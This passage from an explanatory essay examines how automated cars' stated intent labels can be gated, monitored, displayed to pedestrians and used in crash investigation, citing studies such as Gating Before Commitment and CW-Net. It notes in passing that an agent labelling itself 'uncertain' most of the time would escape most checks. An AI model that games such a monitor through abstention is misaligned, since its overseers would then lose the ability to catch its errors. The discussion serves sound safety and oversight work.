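A program can fill in the last column only after one of the two has crossed, so that column can't help prevent anything. The middle row contains the one plan that contradicted its label, and the probabilities show that this decision was closer than the others. The pedestrian's wave caused the switch at 4.0 seconds, but the record doesn't contain that reason. An investigator would need camera images with matching times to find it. The record should also identify the read-back rule, since Commit2Drive and DriveMA give different labels to the same braking.

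### Stopping an act before it happens

Fixed rules can block some labels, but other acts are wrong only because of what another road user is doing. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, tested a gate for such cases. Every tenth of a second, their planner commits to a path for the next second. Just before it does, the gate compares the path with a guess about the other vehicle's intention. A small language model makes this guess from a text description of positions and speeds, choosing "yield", "block", "merge", "pass" or "uncertain". The labels therefore describe the other vehicle's intention rather than the car's own.

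The gate calculates a score for each moment:

s = (1 − c) + d

Here c is the model's confidence in its label. The disagreement d comes from a fixed table and runs from 0, if the car's path fits the label, to 1, if it contradicts it. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the gate uses a running average:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × s

When the average reaches a threshold, the gate forbids sideways corrections and steers the planned path back toward the middle of the lane.

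The main test replays a video of a real crash on a two-lane rural road. After a pickup passed in the opposite direction, the automated car steered across the centerline, left the road and rolled over. Xu and Sankar didn't have the car's software, so they built a simple planner that makes the same error. At the critical moment, the model's label was "pass" with a confidence of 0.51, but the car's path crossed the lane, which counts as a disagreement of 0.8. The score was 0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29, which added about 0.39 to the average. The gate fired 72 milliseconds after the car began to drift and 161 milliseconds before it would have left its corridor, and the car stayed inside. All ten replays had this result, but they make identical decisions, so they amount to a single test.

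A simpler check, which tested only whether the planned path stayed in the corridor, detected the error 100 milliseconds after the pickup had passed, compared with 238 for the gate. The researchers let this check signal an error but not change the path, so the experiment doesn't show that preventing the crash required a guess about intentions. They also replayed four other recorded crashes. In all four, the gate fired before the drift began, but the car was already at the edge of its corridor and the repair failed to keep it inside.

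The first version of the gate often fired for no good reason. It gave the label "uncertain" a disagreement of 0.5, treating uncertainty about the other driver's intention as half a conflict. With a confidence of 0.8, an uncertain moment scored 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. This was above the threshold of 0.55, so a few such moments in a row were enough to fire the gate. In 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving this happened nine times, or 1.54 times a minute.

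In the second version, "uncertain" counts as an abstention and adds no disagreement, so the same moment scores only 0.2, and the gate can't fire while the label is "uncertain". False triggers fell to two, or 0.341 a minute, even though Xu and Sankar had lowered the threshold to 0.35. That is still about 20 an hour, and two events are too few for a precise rate. On highway recordings unlike those used to tune the gate, the second version fired 7.5 times a minute. The change also removed an apparent success in one of the four crashes, where the first version had fired 0.1 seconds before the drift, mostly because of uncertain labels. The second version fired 1.1 seconds after it.

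A gate that checks an agent's own labels should not raise an alarm for "undecided", because otherwise an agent that reports its uncertainty will set off the most alarms. But an agent that outputs "undecided" more than half the time would then escape most checks, and "uncertain" made up 55% of the labels that Xu and Sankar used for training.

Guessing another driver's intention was the weakest part of the system. In validation, the model recognized only 5% of the vehicles that were yielding, although there were few of them. On recorded traffic, a rule based only on motion across the lane detected 80.0% of conflicts, compared with 23.4% for the full score at the same false positive rate. A gate that reads the car's own label avoids this guesswork, provided the label affects the plan.

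The model and the gate together need about 38 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle. No remote operator could review a path in that time, so people have to set the gate's rules in advance. There is usually more time to check a software agent's actions, but its gate can fail too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined customer-service agents and found that 60 of 540 runs without gates committed to an action too early. Fifty-eight of those were in the airline tasks, where the policy requires the agent to refuse requests under many conditions. The gates meant to prevent this did not behave as expected when the researchers switched them on.

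### 130 alarms an hour

If nothing stops the act in advance, a program can still compare each label with its plan and alert someone to a mismatch. Suppose a car makes two decisions a second and has a say-do gap of 1.8%, the figure for Commit2Drive. The number of alarms is

2 × 3,600 × 0.018 ≈ 130 an hour

Now suppose that one decision in 10,000 is a dangerous mismatch, such as a "yield" label with a plan to drive in front of a pedestrian:

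2 × 3,600 × 0.0001 = 0.72 an hour

Even if the program detects every dangerous mismatch, only about 1 alarm in 180 signals one. An operator responsible for ten such cars would get an alarm roughly every three seconds and would probably soon stop looking at the alarms.

Comparing labels with the executed motion would work far worse as a live alarm. At Commit2Drive's say-exec gap of 52.4%, it would raise about 3,770 alarms an hour, mostly because the car had changed its decision, and each would arrive seconds too late. This comparison is therefore better suited to later analysis.

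A program can rank alarms by severity, duration and the type of road user the car is in conflict with. Severity depends on what would happen if the car followed its plan. Duration helps separate persistent conflicts from momentary ones. The program can also join consecutive mismatches into one alarm, which would reduce 130 alarms to 26 if mismatches came in runs of five on average. The type of road user matters because a pedestrian or cyclist has no protection in a collision and may already be relying on the car to wait. The next table applies these criteria to four mismatches at the junction.

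| Label | Plan read-back | Counterparty | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Assert | Pedestrian, 12 m ahead | 0.5 s | Brake immediately |
| Yield | Assert | Van, 60 m away | 2 s | Alert the operator |
| Assert | Yield | Pedestrian waving the car through | 0.5 s | Store for later |
| Assert | Yield | Van, with the car already in its lane | 0.5 s | Keep crossing |

The label and the plan differ in the same way in the last two rows, but only the mismatch in the last row is dangerous, because a car that stops there blocks the van's path. The program therefore needs the car's position as well as the two labels. It should rank a mild alarm higher if the mismatch lasts, but raise a serious alarm without waiting to see whether it does.

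Suppose the ranking passes on 95% of dangerous mismatches and 5% of the others. The operator then gets about seven alarms an hour, and one in ten is for a dangerous mismatch. The ranking also misses a dangerous mismatch about every 28 hours, so the program should store every mismatch even if it reports only a few. Ranking can't help when the label and the plan show the same dangerous action, because there is no mismatch to rank.

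### What a safety driver learned from a dashboard

Drivers may also benefit from seeing named variables when no alarm has gone off. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a real car. The car's planner proposes several paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the best. The paper's method, CW-Net, makes these scores depend only on named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". These concepts describe the scene, so they are not intent labels. A dashboard showed an experienced safety driver the probability of each concept as a percentage, along with a map of detected objects and the planned path.

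The researchers describe three situations from a closed course or private lot in which the driver's first explanation was wrong. In the first, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The dashboard instead indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from some parked cars, the probability of that label fell and the car drove on.

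In the second case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The probability of the label "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.

In the third, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

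The cyclist case is a good reason to store both read-backs. The executed motion would read back as "yield" in every test, but the planner's path would read back as "assert". An auditor who had only the executed motion would conclude that the planner could handle cyclists.

Kenny and colleagues also presented the three situations to 120 participants online, showing one group the CW-Net explanations and the other generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first explanation. The average was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones. This shows that CW-Net's explanations helped people reject a wrong idea, but not that they helped people predict the car's next move. *Nature* published a later version of the study in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it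 includes larger online studies with real scenes from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions.

The benefits may be smaller in everyday driving, because the researchers selected the three situations where the explanations had proved useful. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, adds that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so the car probably surprised its driver more often than a finished product would. CW-Net was also often wrong about the scene. In the 2024 tests, its precision was 23%, so about three in four of the concepts it reported did not apply. Such an error can still help a driver, as the imaginary stopped vehicle did, but only if the driver knows that the percentages describe the planner's calculation and not the road. The scoring step receives probabilities, so it may also use leaked information.

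The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* cites the project's page, which reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and warns that production displays must not distract them. A single label such as "yield to the cyclist" should be quicker to read, but it would have revealed the planner's problem only if it had come from the planner rather than the backup system.

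### When the display is wrong

Unlike a safety driver, a pedestrian can't see the planned path or take over the controls. In an experiment that Kaleefathullah and colleagues published in 2022, sixty people stood in a walk-in traffic simulator and decided when to cross in front of approaching automated cars. Some of the cars that yielded showed their intention on a display, which came on one second before or one second after they began to brake. People trusted the car more with the display than without it, and those who saw it before the braking crossed earlier.

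The researchers then had the display come on when the car did not yield. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked onto the road. People who had always seen the display come on after the car braked were not significantly less likely to do so than the other group. Trust dropped after the failure, but on a real road that would have been too late to protect the people who had walked out.

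Suppose a fleet displays "yield" to 1,000 pedestrians but drives on in 20 cases (2%). If 35% of those 20 pedestrians stepped out, seven would be in front of a moving car. Real pedestrians may be more careful than people in a simulator, who can't get hurt. Even so, a 2% mismatch rate that an engineer might accept in a log could be far too high for a public display. The mismatch that matters is between the display and the car's actual motion, because a plan the car abandons half a second later doesn't protect the pedestrian.

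A designer could let the display show "yield" only when the car's plan ends short of the crosswalk and the car is already slowing. The designer could also keep the decider from dropping "yield" too early. These rules would make the display less useful for early crossing but would give people less reason to step out before the car has slowed.

### Reconstructing an incident

After a collision, the record can help an investigator decide which part of the agent to examine first. Suppose the car went ahead of a pedestrian and hit them. The last entries before the collision could take several forms.

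| Label toward the pedestrian | Plan read-back | Executed read-back | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assert | Assert | Perception, or the rule for which parties get a label |
| Assert | Assert | Assert | Decider |
| Yield | Assert | Assert | Executor |
| Yield | Yield | Assert | Brakes and steering |

The investigator also needs the earlier entries, because a car that output "yield" until the last half second and then switched to "assert" has a different problem from one that output "assert" throughout. The probabilities given to the alternatives add some detail. A decider that gave "assert" 51% was close to the right choice, while one that gave it 99% may have misjudged the whole situation.

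Even a clear pattern in the labels doesn't establish what caused a collision. If the label doesn't affect what the executor does, improving the decider won't prevent the next collision. The investigator can check this by running the planner again on the stored scene with the label forced to "yield". That requires the camera images and the exact software version as well as the labels.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires much less to be stored. The car has to record when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when it began an emergency maneuver, and when it detected a collision or a severe failure. Some entries include a reason, such as the driver overriding the system by braking. The regulation doesn't require an entry for the car's intention toward another road user. Such a log can help establish whether the driver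 or the system was in control, but not whether the system had planned to yield.

### Inferring intentions from behavior

Without stored labels, an investigator has to infer intentions from what the car did. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe a method that needs only observations of an agent. A program sorts the observations into a limited number of situations and actions, then counts how often each action follows each situation and where it leads. People then list goals the agent might have. Each goal consists of a set of situations and an action, such as braking when a pedestrian is at a crosswalk ahead. The agent's intention in situation s is the probability that it will reach such a situation and take that action:

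I(s) = Σ P(route from s) × P(desired action at the end of the route)

Suppose that from one point on the road, 70% of recorded drives continue to a crosswalk with a pedestrian, and the car brakes in 90% of those. At that point, the intention to let a pedestrian cross has a value of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The method attributes an intention only if its value is above a chosen threshold, which a more sceptical reader would set higher. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues caution that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous because the agent may not have any.

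In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recordings from the nuScenes dataset. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one of their listed intentions to the car 75.7% of the time, and the probability that the car would then fulfill it was 92.0%. They calculated both figures from the graph itself, so the 92.0% doesn't show how well the method would predict new drives.

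The method can reveal intentions that no designer would put on a list of labels. In the graph, the car had a probable intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time and to let pedestrians cross at crosswalks 1.0% of the time. When it had a probable intention to let pedestrians cross, it slowed or stopped in 83.6% of cases. The other 16.4% could include careless driving, but Montese and colleagues suggest that the car may have driven around people or passed police officers who were directing traffic.

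An incomplete list of goals can lead to a wrong explanation. In one recording, another vehicle cut in while the test car was changing lanes, and the test car braked almost to a halt. The list did not include avoiding a collision. The most probable intention at that moment was a lane change to the right, with a probability of 0.589. When the researchers queried why the car would brake, the program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, although braking had only a 20% chance of making that intention more probable, and by just 0.008. The graph also showed the car's original lane change too late, because part of a lane divider was missing from the map.

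A high intention value can also mean that the agent had little choice. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the value depends on both what the agent tends to choose and what its surroundings make possible. A car in a right-turn-only lane will have a high intention to turn right, even if its route should have taken it left. Montese proposes comparing the value with the highest one the agent could reach by choosing every action for that goal. An intention of 0.30 out of a possible 0.35 suggests that the agent is pursuing the goal, while 0.30 out of a possible 0.95 suggests that it isn't.

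Inferred intentions have a clear advantage over stated labels because an agent can't change them just by writing a different word. But they describe what the agent usually does in similar situations. If a car yields at 95% of crosswalks, the graph will still show an intention to yield when the car is about to go first. A stated label applies to one decision and can warn of the exception. An overseer with both could look for disagreements, such as a "yield" label in a situation where the car has yielded only one time in ten. That label would deserve attention even before the plan contradicts it.

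### Removing a vehicle to find the reason

Neither kind of intention identifies what in the scene led to it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that looks for reasons by changing the scene in a simulator. A language model can remove a vehicle, add one or make one act differently. It then reads the result and writes an explanation, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In one scenario, a car changed lanes to the left after another vehicle cut in front of it. Without that vehicle, the car stayed in its lane, so the lane change was probably a response to the vehicle.

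Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenarios. Another language model compared the explanations with an expert's and rated their correctness from 1 to 5. AXIS raised the average rating by 0.23 to 0.64 points, depending on the model. However, the researchers used the best-rated explanation from all the rounds, which gave AXIS several chances to score well. When the rating model used the explanations to predict a vehicle's next action, its accuracy rose with explanations from two of the five models and fell with those from the other three. No people rated the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they would help an investigator.

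AXIS did poorly when a driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume everyone followed the rules, so they never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. This is a serious weakness for investigating crashes, because they often involve a driver who broke a rule or a person nobody saw in time.

Stored labels would let an investigator use a simulator to test a specific reason for a car's action. Suppose the car output "yield to the pedestrian" and stopped suddenly, and a vehicle hit it from behind. The investigator could remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and run the car's decider again. If the label disappeared, the pedestrian was probably the reason for the stop. If the decider still output "yield to the pedestrian", the investigator would have to look for something else in the scene that the car had mistaken for a person, such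 as a signpost.
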